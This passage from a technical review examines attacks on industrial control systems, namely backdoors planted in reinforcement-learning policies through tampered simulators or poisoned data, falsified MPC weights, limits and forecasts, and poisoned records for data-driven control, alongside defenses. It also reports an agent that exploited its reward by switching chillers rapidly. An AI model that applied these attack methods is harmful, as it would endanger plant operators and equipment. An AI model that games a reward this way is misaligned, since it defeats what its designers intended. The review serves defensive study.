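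I think the basic weakness is likely to carry over to real plants. In Chen and colleagues' voltage tests, deliberately chosen sensor errors did much more harm than random errors of similar size, and small chosen errors also degraded policies for batteries, robots and simulated cars. The percentages probably won't carry over, since they depend on the reward, the size of the changes and the particular agent. The cooling and distillation controllers now in service also have operator limits, alarms and conventional automation around them. To estimate the risk to one of these controllers, its operator would have to test it with those safeguards switched on, using errors sized from its own calibration records and an attacker trained to choose when to introduce them.

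## Hidden behavior planted through simulators and training data

An attacker who misleads a policy by altering its readings has to find changes that move its output the wrong way. An attacker who can influence training can avoid that search by planting a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a chosen trigger. The attacker then only has to make the trigger appear in the policy's inputs.

### Where simulators and training data come from

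Developers usually train an RL policy in a simulator, on logged data, or both, because the bad actions it tries early in training could damage a running plant. A simulator can also run through years of operation quickly.

Yokogawa supplied both the simulator and the controller for the ENEOS column, while Zhan and colleagues used the data center's own logs. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that robot developers often use general-purpose simulators written by others, or rent cloud computers for training. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reports that some buyers skip training and take a finished policy from a vendor or a public repository. Any of these suppliers could shape what the policy learns, and the plant's operator may see only the finished policy.

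### A chosen action and otherwise normal performance

Whoever plants a backdoor has two aims:

$$\pi^{+}\big(a^{+}\mid g(s)\big)\approx 1\qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{\pi^{+}}(s)\approx V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $\pi^{+}$ is the backdoored policy, and $g(s)$ is an ordinary state $s$ with the trigger added. The first aim is that the policy almost always takes the attacker's chosen action $a^{+}$ when the trigger is present, whatever the consequences. The second is that the policy's expected total reward $V$ without the trigger is about the same as that of a normally trained policy $\pi$. For continuous commands such as valve positions, the policy only needs to come close to $a^{+}$.

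In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) added a third condition, that the trigger should have little effect on a normally trained policy. This condition distinguishes a backdoor from the ordinary fragility that observation perturbations exploit. The trigger can be a single unusual input, such as a patch of pixels in a video game, or a sequence spread over many steps.

In *UNIDOOR* (2025), keeping the backdoor active made policies fail every time at two simple control problems: balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill.

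### From altered rewards to altered simulators

Kiourti and colleagues were the first to plant hidden behavior in deep RL policies, which they did on six Atari games. Their stronger attacker is a company hired to do the training, which can change the policy's observations, actions and rewards. The weaker one supplies a tampered training environment and can change only observations and rewards. When the trigger is present, both attackers reward the policy for taking the action they chose and penalize it for any other. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025 percent, was enough to plant the behavior.

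Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that a fixed false reward fails in some tasks because later rewards outweigh it, so the policy ignores the trigger. In other tasks, the policy takes a slower route to collect more of the false rewards, which harms its normal performance. Their attacker has broken into the training computer and waits until an episode ends, then edits some of the stored observations and rewards before the policy learns from them. Because the attacker can see the whole episode, they can size each change so that the policy learns to respond to the trigger and still performs well without it. The attack worked in six environments, including simulated driving and stock trading, with less than 0.05 percent of the data altered.

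Rathbun, Lin and colleagues assume much less access. Their attacker writes a simulator, releases it, and has no further contact with the victim. Many robot simulators return only the next state, and the user's own code computes the reward, so this attacker can neither see rewards nor change them. The simulator occasionally shows the trigger. If the policy responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulation carries on normally. Otherwise the simulator replaces the policy's commands with random ones for a while. Random commands tend to score badly on any task, so training on the victim's own reward leads the policy to take the chosen action when the trigger appears.

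The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. Under that assumption, any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears, and is also optimal at the original task. Better training therefore doesn't remove the backdoor. Real training only approximates an optimal policy, so the researchers also measured how often the attack worked. The table gives their results for continuous control, all from simulation, with the trigger shown in 1 percent of training steps.

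| Task | Chosen action taken | Normal reward, backdoored | Normal reward, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running (Half Cheetah) | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopping (Hopper) | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reaching (Reacher) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Crossing an intersection | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Carrying a ball on a plate | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

The differences in normal reward are about as large as the ordinary variation between runs, or smaller. In the first three tasks, however, the trigger was an extra input that switched on, which an engineer checking a plant controller's list of inputs would probably notice. In the last two, the trigger was a plus-shaped object in view of a depth camera. The team then ran those two policies on real robots. With the trigger in view, one policy's robot drove into another robot, and the other policy's robot turned sharply and dropped its ball. The team reported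 videos and recorded speeds from the robot tests, but no success rate.

The lesson may be weaker in a slow plant, where conventional loops and limits can correct a few random setpoints before they do much harm. But a vendor that builds a simulator for one plant usually knows the task and may also write the reward. A dishonest employee there could have nearly as much access as the hired trainer in the work of Kiourti and colleagues.

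Logged data can also carry a backdoor. BAFFLE, a 2024 attack cited in *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), inserted one by poisoning a dataset for offline RL, the method Zhan and colleagues used for cooling. Controllers that learn a model of the plant have a related weakness. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) studies an attacker who alters the data from which an agent learns how its environment responds, without touching the learning algorithm.

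### Triggers that reach only some of the sensors

In most of these experiments, the attacker controls every part of the trigger. In a plant with dozens of sensors, an attacker might control two or three while the rest vary with the weather and the load. The policy would then receive the same trigger alongside different readings each time.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. The attacker could place a printed patch on the floor in the camera's view but could not alter the laser's distance readings. Three earlier attacks, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets, succeeded in 21 to 57 percent of trials on the real robot. Training the policy on varied patches, placed at the steps that mattered most for learning, raised the success rate to 83.5 percent. The same method with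 a single fixed patch succeeded in 43.4 percent of trials. Without a patch, the robot still reached its goal in 89.1 percent of trials, compared with 91.1 percent for a clean policy.

Limited access to the inputs therefore made the attack harder without preventing it, but the attacker had other advantages. The method altered 5 percent of training steps, far more than the attacks above. Tripling that share cut normal success to 81.6 percent, which a buyer might notice. The method also included a training step that pushed the policy directly toward the chosen behavior, which someone who only supplied data could not have added.

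Readings in a plant also constrain each other more than a laser scan and a camera image do, so a trigger made of false flow and temperature readings might fail a simple heat-balance check before the policy acted on it.

### The missing evidence from plants and grids

Nearly all the evidence comes from games and robots. A search of research preprints found no demonstration of a triggered backdoor in a plant, building or grid controller, although one may have been published elsewhere. In the closest case, Chen, Chin and colleagues used a simulated mobile-phone network to test backdoored policies that assign phones to base stations and set transmission power.

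Researchers seem to have left this gap partly because they assumed that training was safe. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on machine learning in power grids, gives that assumption as the reason it found much less work on poisoned training data than on false inputs during operation. The review includes one poisoned RL agent, which set energy prices. Poisoning could stall its learning, make it lose money or raise peak demand, but the attack had no trigger.

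Chen and colleagues, who misled voltage controllers with altered readings, likewise assumed that an attacker could not easily compromise the policy itself, because grid operators often keep a secure copy. A secure copy protects against later tampering, but it also contains any backdoor that was already in the policy when the operator stored it.

Few people appear to have tried such an attack on a plant, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that plants are safe. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues' method does not depend on anything specific to robots. But plant controllers differ from robots in their inputs, speed and the limits around them, so the success rates above are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve on a plant controller.

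### Simulator errors that nobody planted

A policy can also learn harmful behavior from a simulator that nobody has tampered with. Training favors whatever scores well, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong. For example, if a chiller model leaves out the energy and wear of starting a compressor, a policy trained on it may learn to switch chillers on and off every few minutes to follow the load exactly. This looks efficient in simulation but wears out the real machines. A controller can also learn the wrong behavior from logs, as when the networks of Luo and colleagues learned to ignore the commands.

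Errors like these tend to show up soon after the policy starts running the real plant. But if the simulator is wrong only in rare conditions, such as extreme cold or the loss of a pump, the policy may run well for months before they occur. The resulting failure would look much like a backdoor to the operator. The main difference is that an attacker can choose a trigger that tests are unlikely to include.

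### Why acceptance tests miss a rare trigger

An acceptance test usually runs a controller under a range of conditions and checks that it saves energy and stays within limits, and a backdoored policy is trained to pass it. Chen, Chin and colleagues ran backdoored policies normally, for up to 1,000 episodes with each of 500 random seeds, and never set off the hidden behavior. When they fed in random inputs instead, they found a trigger with only 1 to 3 percent of seeds in four of their five tasks, and with 59 percent in the fifth.

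A plant test would have similar trouble. Suppose a trigger requires each of five readings to be in a particular tenth of its range at the same moment. If the readings varied independently, this would happen about once in 100,000 samples. A month of testing with one sample every five minutes gives 8,640 samples, so the chance of seeing the trigger is about 8 percent. An attacker could also pick a combination that never occurs in normal operation, and ordinary testing would then miss it, however long it ran. Testing in the supplier's simulator is even weaker, because the supplier controls when the trigger appears there.

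### Checking simulators and data

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators because reviewers can read the code, but acknowledge that reviewers can miss things. Developers often randomize a simulator's physics, sensor noise and commands to prepare a policy for the real world, a technique called domain randomization. A reviewer could easily mistake the attack's random commands for part of this technique.

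Unlike many robot developers, plant operators can replay years of recorded commands through the simulator and compare the simulated temperatures and flows with the ones the plant recorded. This check is good at finding modeling errors but less likely to find a backdoor that stays inactive during replays.

A record of where the simulator came from, who changed it and which version trained the policy would at least let investigators trace a problem. The same record should cover the logs, the reward code and the training computer. A checksum, a short code that changes if a file changes, can show that nobody has edited the logs since the operator stored them. But it would not catch an attack like SleeperNets, which edits data in the computer's memory during training.

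Training a single policy in two independently built simulators works better against mistakes than against backdoors. A policy that exploits an error in one simulator will lose reward in the other, unless both contain the same faulty equations. But a backdoor's trigger never appears in an uncompromised second simulator, so training there does little to remove the policy's response to it. Training a separate policy in each simulator and comparing their outputs during operation may be more useful, since a trigger planted in one simulator should make the two policies disagree when it appears. None of the studies above tested either arrangement, and two sound policies will sometimes disagree.

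### Finding and removing backdoors

Chen, Chin and colleagues replaced random testing with a guided search that tries input sequences and concentrates on those that lower the policy's reward. The search found triggers with at least 91 percent of seeds in four tasks, and with 73.5 percent in the hardest, a version of the phone network in which the trigger rarely activated the backdoor. It found none in clean policies. The search needs only the policy's outputs and a simulator, so it is practical for testing a controller bought from a vendor.

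Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the search can miss rare triggers, as its designers acknowledge. The search also looks for lost reward, so if the reward counts only energy, it could miss a backdoor that wears out a pump unless engineers add pump wear to the search's score.

Pruning is meant to repair the policy by removing the neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, often with some retraining afterward. It generally requires the network's parameters or clean data, and a vendor may refuse to share the parameters. Yu and colleagues tested one pruning method, BIRD, which recovered about 88 percent of the performance lost to standard attacks, but 64 percent when the attack kept its reward changes small. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues doubt that a victim would have clean data when the simulator is malicious. A plant operator may be more likely to have it, since its own logs come from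 real equipment, but they cover only conditions the plant has experienced.

Other defenses monitor the policy while it runs. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) models which actions normally go with which situations and flags steps that don't fit. Given one triggered step and one normal step, the detector ranked the triggered one as more suspicious about 86 percent of the time, averaged over seven games. The detector could help an investigation, but it would probably raise too many false alarms to justify interrupting a plant.

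The method of Yu and colleagues monitors the policy's action probabilities and replaces some actions when a shift persists. It restored performance almost completely, even against the attack that weakened BIRD. However, it responds only after five suspicious steps in a row, which would take 25 minutes on a controller that acts every five minutes. Like the detector of Guo and Huang, it needs examples of clean operation, and it may need recalibration when conditions change, as they do every season in a cooling plant. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested it against attackers who try to keep the shift small.

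Before handing over control, an operator can run the policy in shadow mode, in which it receives live readings but its commands are not carried out. The six months in which the ENEOS controller only made recommendations served a similar purpose. Shadow mode exposes many accidental faults with little effort, because engineers can see what the policy would do with real sensor noise and weather. It does not show how the plant would have responded, and it reveals a backdoor only if the trigger occurs. Engineers can make finding a backdoor more likely by running a second copy of the policy on altered versions of the live readings, including combinations that a trigger search has marked as suspicious.

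## Tampering with what a predictive controller optimizes

A predictive controller uses its objective, limits and forecasts every time it plans, so an attacker who can edit them can redirect the plant at the next control step, without altering a sensor reading or planting a backdoor. Editing an RL policy's reward after training has no effect until someone retrains the policy. However, the RL controller of Luo and colleagues is vulnerable in the same way as a predictive controller, because it searches for its actions during operation.

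### The parts of the problem

This version of the MPC problem shows everything an attacker could alter:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\;\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell_{w}(x_k,u_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f_{\theta}(x_k,u_k,\hat d_k),\;\;x_k\in\mathcal{X},\;\;u_k\in\mathcal{U}$$

Here $w$ are the cost weights, including energy prices, and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The $\hat d_k$ are forecasts of things the controller can't influence, such as weather or electricity demand. The starting state $x_0$ comes from the sensors, so falsifying it is an attack on observations. The table shows common arrangements, though sites differ.

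| Part | Where it usually sits | Who usually changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A file on the MPC server or in the cloud | Vendor, control engineers or an automatic retraining job |
| Forecast | A weather service, market or grid operator outside the plant | The provider, often every hour |
| Cost weights and prices | The MPC's configuration | Control engineers or a price feed |
| Constraints | The same configuration, sometimes copied from the control system | Control engineers, and operators within a set range |
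| Solver | A software library on the MPC server | The vendor, through updates |

During routine testing, Rockwell Automation (2024) found that its MPC software, Pavilion8, gave users access to functions they should not have had. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, warned that an attacker could use the flaw to change settings. CISA's *Rockwell Automation Pavilion 8* (2024) describes another flaw, which could let an attacker create new users, and CISA's *Rockwell Automation Pavilion8* describes a management console that required no authentication. These advisories are evidence that outsiders could have reached an MPC's configuration, but they are not evidence that anyone did.

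### A false weight and a false model

Suppose a room is $e$ degrees too warm, and each unit of cooling $u$ lowers its temperature by $g$ degrees. Cooling costs $c$ per unit, and $w$ sets the penalty on the remaining error. The controller minimizes

$$J(u)=c\,u+w\,(e-g\,u)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e-g\,u^{*}=\frac{c}{2wg}$$

The second expression comes from setting the derivative of $J$ to zero. The controller leaves a small error because removing it would add more to $J$ than the penalty does. With $c=4$, $g=1$ and $w=10$, the error is 0.2 degrees. If an attacker lowers $w$ to 1, the error grows to 2 degrees, and every command is still optimal for the problem as configured.

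This would look like an improvement in the controller's own cost figure. If the room starts 5 degrees too warm, the reported cost falls from 19.6 to 16, although the action chosen under the lowered weight would cost 52 under the original one. Raising the price $c$ from 4 to 40 would have the same effect on the temperature as lowering the weight.

A false model is easier to notice than a false weight. If someone doubles the stored value of $g$ and leaves the weight at 10, the controller predicts an error of 0.1 degrees, but its first command leaves the room 2.55 degrees too warm. Comparing predictions with later measurements would reveal the problem. That comparison can't reveal the false weight, because the predicted and measured errors are both 2 degrees. To notice the false weight, someone has to compare the temperature with a target kept outside the optimizer.

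### Why false limits do more harm

A hard limit of 1 degree would have capped the error in this example, so an attacker may gain more by changing the limits. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) compared false cost parameters with false limits on a simulated ventilation fan whose controller minimized power within an operating envelope. The false cost parameters raised power use by only 2 percent, though one was wrong by 41 percent. Limits wrong by at most 10 percent raised power use by 27 percent when the attacker tightened the envelope. When the attacker loosened it, the fan ran outside its true envelope.

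The lowest-cost plan often lies at a limit, so moving the limit moves the plan. Changing the costs may matter much less. In the fan example, the false costs mostly shifted the plan in a direction that hardly affected the true cost. Bakker and colleagues also proved that in convex problems, small changes to the costs do not alter the plan if the limits already determine it. A false weight did so much damage in the room example because there were no limits and the weight changed tenfold.

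An engineer can find a false limit by comparing the optimizer's configuration with the control system's limits and the equipment's ratings. A false limit may also be present if the plant starts running steadily at a value it used to pass through only occasionally.

### Forged forecasts

Bakker and colleagues also tested a simulated building with a fan, a heater and a chiller. False values for the room's thermal properties raised power use by 2 to 4 percent, while a false outdoor temperature, wrong by about 0.45 °C on average, raised it by 10 to 12 percent. The false temperature made the controller run the heater and the chiller at the same time. An interlock against simultaneous heating and cooling would have prevented most of the increase. The controller predicted a rise of only about 6 percent, so metered electricity use would have exceeded its prediction.

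Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022) report much larger figures in *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*. They used real hourly data from the eastern United States to simulate a grid battery that charges and discharges according to a demand forecast. An attacker who knew the controller's model and costs forged the forecast, which raised the control cost by 85, 1,000 or 8,500 percent, depending on the size of the change. The added cost grows with the square of the forecast error, so a change ten times larger adds a hundred times as much. The most damaging forgery doesn't depend on the real forecast or the battery's charge, so an attacker could calculate it in advance.

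The cost that rose 8,500 percent is the sum of squared deviations from a half-full battery and squared charging rates, not an electricity bill. Because these terms are squared, an 86-fold increase corresponds to swings about nine times as large. This controller had no constraints, and the cost formula fixes all 120 hourly actions from one forecast. A real MPC would measure the charge every hour and correct its plan, which should greatly reduce the damage.

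In a version with limits on charging and discharging, Li and colleagues forged forecasts to maximize the largest command. That command rose by up to 53 percent, while cost changed much less, so an operator who monitored only cost could miss the attack. They also point out that a forged forecast could make the optimization problem infeasible (no plan satisfies all the constraints), but they don't demonstrate this in their experiments.

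Operators can compare each forecast with what later happened and with a second provider's forecast. Forecast errors accumulate in a battery's charge, so the most damaging forged forecast probably errs in the same direction for many hours. Averaging the errors helps expose this bias. If hourly errors in a genuine forecast are independent and typically 3 percent, their average over 100 hours is about 0.3 percent, and a steady 1 percent bias would stand out. Real forecast errors tend to persist from one hour to the next, so the test would need more time.

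### The solver and problems with no solution

Changing a solver's tolerance or time limit can make it return a plan that is wasteful or slightly violates a constraint. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. For convex problems, a small independent program can confirm that the plan meets every constraint and that no other feasible plan does appreciably better on the objective. This check covers only the solver, so a correct solution to a falsified problem would pass.

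An attacker can also make the optimization problem impossible to solve. If the chillers can remove 100 units of heat and a forged forecast predicts 120, there may be no plan that keeps the temperature within its limit. The solver then returns an error instead of a usable command, so the designers must decide in advance what happens in that case.

Some controllers repeat the last command or continue with the previous plan. With 12 five-minute steps, that plan covers another 55 minutes after its first step. Others hand over to conventional control. Many designers avoid the problem with soft constraints, which allow the plant to pass a limit at a price:

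$$x_k\le x_{\max}+s_k,\qquad s_k\ge 0,\qquad\text{with}\;\;\rho\sum_k s_k\;\;\text{added to the cost}$$

The slack $s_k$ is the amount by which the plan exceeds the limit, and $\rho$ is the penalty per unit of slack. Actuator limits stay hard because a valve can't open beyond 100 percent. Designers can also rank the soft limits so that the controller exceeds comfort limits before equipment limits.

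Softening a limit gives an attacker another weight to change, the penalty $\rho$ for exceeding the limit. In the room example with $w$ lowered to 1, a soft limit of 1 degree holds only if $\rho$ is at least 2. With $\rho=1$, the error settles at 1.5 degrees. With the original $w$, the error stays at 0.2 degrees whatever the value of $\rho$, so a lowered $\rho$ could go unnoticed until someone also changed $w$.

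Infeasibility triggers an obvious error that soft constraints can hide, so operators should get an alarm whenever a plan uses slack on an important limit. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the plant could still keep forcing it onto its fallback.

### When records replace the model

Data-driven predictive control has no explicit model to falsify, but its records do the same job. A leading version, data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), cuts old records into short windows and makes each window a column of a matrix. It then looks for a combination $g$ of these columns that matches what the plant has just done:

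$$\begin{bmatrix}U_p\\Y_p\\U_f\\Y_f\end{bmatrix}g=\begin{bmatrix}u_p\\y_p\\u_f\\y_f\end{bmatrix}$$

The left side contains the recorded inputs $U$ and outputs $Y$, with each window split into an earlier part $p$ and a later part $f$. On the right, $u_p$ and $y_p$ are the latest inputs and measurements, $u_f$ is the planned inputs, and $y_f$ is the predicted outputs. If the plant is linear and free of noise, and the recorded inputs varied enough, every possible trajectory is a combination of recorded ones, so DeePC chooses the same commands as an MPC with a perfect model.

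An attacker can alter either the old records or the latest measurements. In *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) altered the latest measurements, which operators have less time to validate. An attacker can also falsify these without breaking encryption, for instance by warming a temperature sensor. In simulations of a small drone, their chosen changes increased the tracking error more than ten times as much as random changes of the same size. The simulated attacker knew all the controller's settings. Other researchers have used this kind of controller for heating and air conditioning, but the factor of ten may not apply to a slow cooling plant, because the drone was much more sensitive than a simple system of masses and springs.

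Altering the old records has a longer-lasting effect, because every later plan depends on them and the attacker no longer needs access to the plant.

### Poisoned records that produce unstable controllers

Two studies from 2026 examine controllers that engineers calculate once from recorded data. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can alter the records so that any linear feedback controller that looks stable on the altered records makes the real plant unstable. The attacker needs the records, but not a model of the plant or knowledge of the design method.

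The proof uses the factors by which disturbances grow or shrink at each time step, known as eigenvalues. A controlled plant is stable if they all have magnitude below 1. The false records shift each apparent eigenvalue $\tilde\lambda_i$ by a fixed amount $\delta$ from the true one, $\lambda_i$:

$$\lambda_i=\tilde\lambda_i-\delta,\qquad |\lambda_i|\ge|\delta|-|\tilde\lambda_i|>2-1=1\quad\text{if}\;\;|\delta|\ge 2$$

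The engineers choose a controller that keeps every $|\tilde\lambda_i|$ below 1, which guarantees that every true eigenvalue has magnitude above 1. On a simulated chemical reactor, the controller looked stable on the false data, but the reactor's state diverged exponentially.

However, a shift of 2 is very large. A slowly changing temperature might keep 95 percent of any deviation from one sample to the next. In the false records, the deviation would appear either to nearly triple each time or to change sign and grow. The falsified reactor record also moved far from the true one within a few samples. An engineer who plotted the data would have a good chance of noticing the attack, but an automatic design process might not check. With a smaller shift, this method no longer guarantees instability.

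*Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to avoid detection. The defender fits the best available model to the records, adds up the squared prediction errors, scaled by the normal noise, and raises an alarm if the total is high. The attacker applies one fixed transformation to all the measurements, chosen so that the records fit a different plant equally well. In the simplest case, the transformation changes the sign of every measured deviation. The data then seem to come from a plant that responds to each command in the opposite direction, so a controller designed from them pushes the real plant the wrong way.

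The attack was tested on a simulated suspension system. The table gives the largest eigenvalue magnitude of the controlled system, which is stable when this value is below 1. Both comparison attacks made changes of roughly similar overall size.

| Design data | Largest eigenvalue magnitude | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.924 | Zero |
| Random changes | 0.948 | 60,200 |
| Earlier attack | 1.234 | 22,100 |
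| Score-preserving attack | 2.674 | Effectively zero |

At 2.674, a disturbance grows more than a hundredfold in about five steps. But the attacker needs to know the true model, the design method and the detector, and to control every state measurement. The changes also have to be large. When the researchers reduced them to about 40 percent, the system remained barely stable, at 0.990.

The proof also assumes that the defender knows nothing about how commands affect the plant. Engineers usually know something, for example that opening a chilled-water valve doesn't warm the room. A detector that used this knowledge would reject a simple sign reversal, though it might accept subtler transformations.

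### What poisoned data cannot reveal

A better anomaly score would not fully solve the problem. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves that no test using the dataset alone can rule out poisoning. The proof assumes that the recorded inputs and some outputs are in protected storage, and that an attacker can change the other outputs in any way.

An attacker who alters one sensor's data can make the dataset from one plant identical to the genuine dataset from another. Suppose one sensor's record is 10 and another's is 20. The second value may be genuine, or the sensor may have read 30 before an attacker subtracted the first sensor's value from it. If the attacker does this throughout, the data can't show which plant they came from, even if engineers know that the attacker reached only one sensor. With a trusted model, engineers would know how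 the two sensors' readings should relate and could use redundant readings to find the false one. Purely data-driven control has to learn that relationship from the data.

The researchers also concluded that unprotected records can't improve a worst-case guarantee, so a designer who wants one loses nothing by ignoring them. Any plant that fits the protected records also fits the full dataset, because an attack could explain every disagreement with the unprotected records.

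Second, the dataset can't be used to guarantee that an unprotected output will stay within a hard limit, because some plant consistent with the data would break that limit, though the real plant may not. Shinohara and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the records of every output that has a hard safety limit. This is practical because a plant usually has far fewer safety-critical measurements than sensors.

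### Secure DeePC

Shinohara and colleagues also designed Secure DeePC, which uses new measurements to recover from poisoning. At first it plans with only the protected records and enforces only the limits on protected outputs. It also adds small random changes to its commands so the new data cover enough of the plant's behavior.

Once the commands have varied enough, the controller learns a matrix $F$ that calculates the unprotected outputs from recent inputs and protected outputs:

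$$y_{\mathcal U}(k)=F\,\zeta(k)$$

Here $\zeta(k)$ contains the last few inputs and protected outputs, and $y_{\mathcal U}(k)$ contains the unprotected outputs. Because the same plant produced the old records, the controller can apply $F$ to their protected part and reconstruct what the unprotected sensors should have recorded. Any difference between the reconstructed and stored values identifies the poisoning. The controller then runs ordinary DeePC on the repaired records, with all the limits in force.

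The researchers proved that, with probability 1, Secure DeePC matches an MPC with a perfect model after a finite time. The proof requires that the plant is linear, that the protected outputs contain enough information to determine its full state, and that the original inputs varied enough. Once the controller switches to repaired records, each planning problem must also have a feasible solution.

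They tested it on a simulated cart balancing a pendulum, with the position and angle records protected and the speed records poisoned. Ordinary DeePC became unstable in all 20 trials. A version that permanently ignored the speed records followed its targets well but broke the speed limit. Secure DeePC broke the speed limit briefly at the start, then stayed within every limit.

That initial period could be much longer in a cooling plant. The researchers' formula for a number of steps that is always enough gives 39 for the pendulum, or about four seconds. For a plant with 12 inputs, the same window length and a command every five minutes, it gives 259 steps, or nearly 22 hours. Secure DeePC would not enforce limits on the unprotected outputs during that time, so other equipment would have to.

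The method also requires live measurements that have not been tampered with. An attacker who also altered these, as Yu, Zhao and colleagues did, might corrupt the repair. Real sensors are also noisy, which prevents exact reconstruction. Shinohara and colleagues leave both problems to future work. For now, their results on what cannot be proved from the data are more useful to plant operators than the controller itself.

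### Protecting the configuration and the data

A digital signature lets the controller reject any weights, limits, model or records that someone has changed since an authorized engineer signed them. This would stop many edits made through a stolen account or a flaw like the ones in Pavilion8, if the signing key is stored on a different system. A signature doesn't show that the signed values were sensible, so change control still matters. A model that retrains every day is harder to protect, because the training computer needs a key that an intruder might use. Forecasts can also be signed, which proves who sent them but not that they are accurate.

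Plausibility limits can catch bad values regardless of who enters them. Engineers can derive the limits from the largest acceptable error. In the room example, with $c=4$ and $g=1$, keeping the error below 0.5 degrees requires $w$ to be above 4. The check has to cover the ratio of price to weight, since an attacker could otherwise raise $c$ instead of lowering $w$. For a learned model with thousands of parameters, limits on individual values mean little, so it is better to test the model's behavior, for instance by checking that more cooling always lowers the predicted temperature.

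Protected reference data are also useful for controllers other than DeePC. After any change, engineers can run the controller on a fixed set of past situations and compare its commands with the previous version's. This would expose the false weight, and would also expose a false limit or solver setting if it affects the commands in at least one of those situations. The comparison has to run on a separate computer with its own copy of the data, or an attacker could falsify both the comparison and the data.

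Monitoring the controller's inputs and outputs is a weaker defense here. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) proposes designing an MPC so that it can detect attacks on its measurements and commands. But when an attacker changes a weight in the controller's objective, the measurements and commands are still genuine, and the plant still responds to the commands as the model predicts.

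When a check fails, restoring the last trusted configuration is safer than guessing what the attacker changed. In Bakker and colleagues' fan example, a controller that corrected for a nonexistent attack went more than twice as far outside the envelope as a real attack had pushed it.

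## Damage caused by commands that each stay within limits

A controller can wear out the machine it runs even when its readings are accurate, its training is sound and its configuration is untouched. Operators usually limit each command separately. For example, a valve may open anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and a compressor may be on or off. Many kinds of damage depend on how often the commands change or in what order, which these limits don't restrict.

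Starting a motor heats its windings and strains its shaft much more than steady running does. Metal that repeatedly warms and cools can crack, even if every temperature is within limits. A fan may have a resonant speed within its normal range, at which small vibrations build up. Passing through that speed quickly does little harm, but staying there can break a blade. A batch of product kept slightly too warm for days may spoil without leaving its permitted temperature band. A safety envelope defined only on present readings does not account for this history unless its designers add accumulated damage as a quantity to track.

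### Adding up the damage

Engineers often estimate accumulated damage with Miner's rule. If a part survives $N(S)$ cycles of severity $S$, each of those cycles uses up $1/N(S)$ of its life, and the fractions add up:

$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{N(S_i)},\qquad\text{with failure expected at}\;\;D=1$$

A motor that can be started 100,000 times lasts 27 years at 10 starts a day, but less than two years at six starts an hour. A controller that acts every five minutes and reverses its on/off command each time starts the motor six times an hour.

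The number of load swings a metal part can survive falls steeply as the swings get larger. A common model of metal fatigue makes this number, $N(S)$, proportional to $S^{-\alpha}$, where $S$ is the size of each swing. If $\alpha$ is 3, doubling $S$ cuts the number to an eighth.

Identical parts don't all fail after the same number of cycles, because each has different tiny flaws. Engineers therefore choose a failure rate, such as 5 percent, and use the number of cycles at which that share of test specimens has failed. Cartiaux, Ehrlacher and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic formulation of Miner's rule and application to structural fatigue*, proved that 5 percent of parts will also have failed when $D$ reaches 1 under varying loads, given certain assumptions, one of which is that all the randomness comes from a part's initial condition. Miner's rule also ignores the order of the loads,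 which can matter in real metal. The rule is better suited to setting a damage budget than to predicting when a particular motor will fail.

### Excessive switching that nobody intended

A learned controller can wear out a machine quickly if its reward favors frequent switching. In *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Dutta and colleagues, 2022), one RL agent in a simulated plant with two chillers turned them on and off every five minutes. The reward included a term for sharing running time equally between the chillers, which was meant to reduce wear. The agent learned to switch rapidly because doing so raised this term immediately. It ended training with a slightly higher reward than an agent that ran each chiller for hours at a time, although such rapid switching would have damaged real chillers.

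The team had also tried penalizing frequent switching, but the agents then struggled to learn anything useful. The team succeeded by splitting the work between two agents. One made the on/off decisions and could go up to four hours without switching the chillers on or off, while the other adjusted their temperature setpoints. This arrangement used 10 percent less energy than the agent that switched every five minutes, partly because starting a chiller takes extra energy.

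The training algorithm can matter as much as the reward. In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) trained two agents to run a simulated heat pump, one with the algorithm SAC and the other with PPO. Both had the same inputs and the same reward function, which penalized each compressor start. The SAC agent kept the compressor running at varying power and never restarted it. The PPO agent started it 4.3 times a day in the coldest period and 2.6 times a day in a typical one. The ordinary controller started it 1.1 and 1.5 times a day in those periods.

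This warning is weaker than it first appears. The researchers assume that a compressor lasts about 150,000 starts, which it would take 96 years to reach at 4.3 starts a day. They also trained only one agent with each algorithm, so the difference may partly be luck. The chiller agent's switching was much more dangerous, because at six starts an hour it would reach 150,000 in less than three years.

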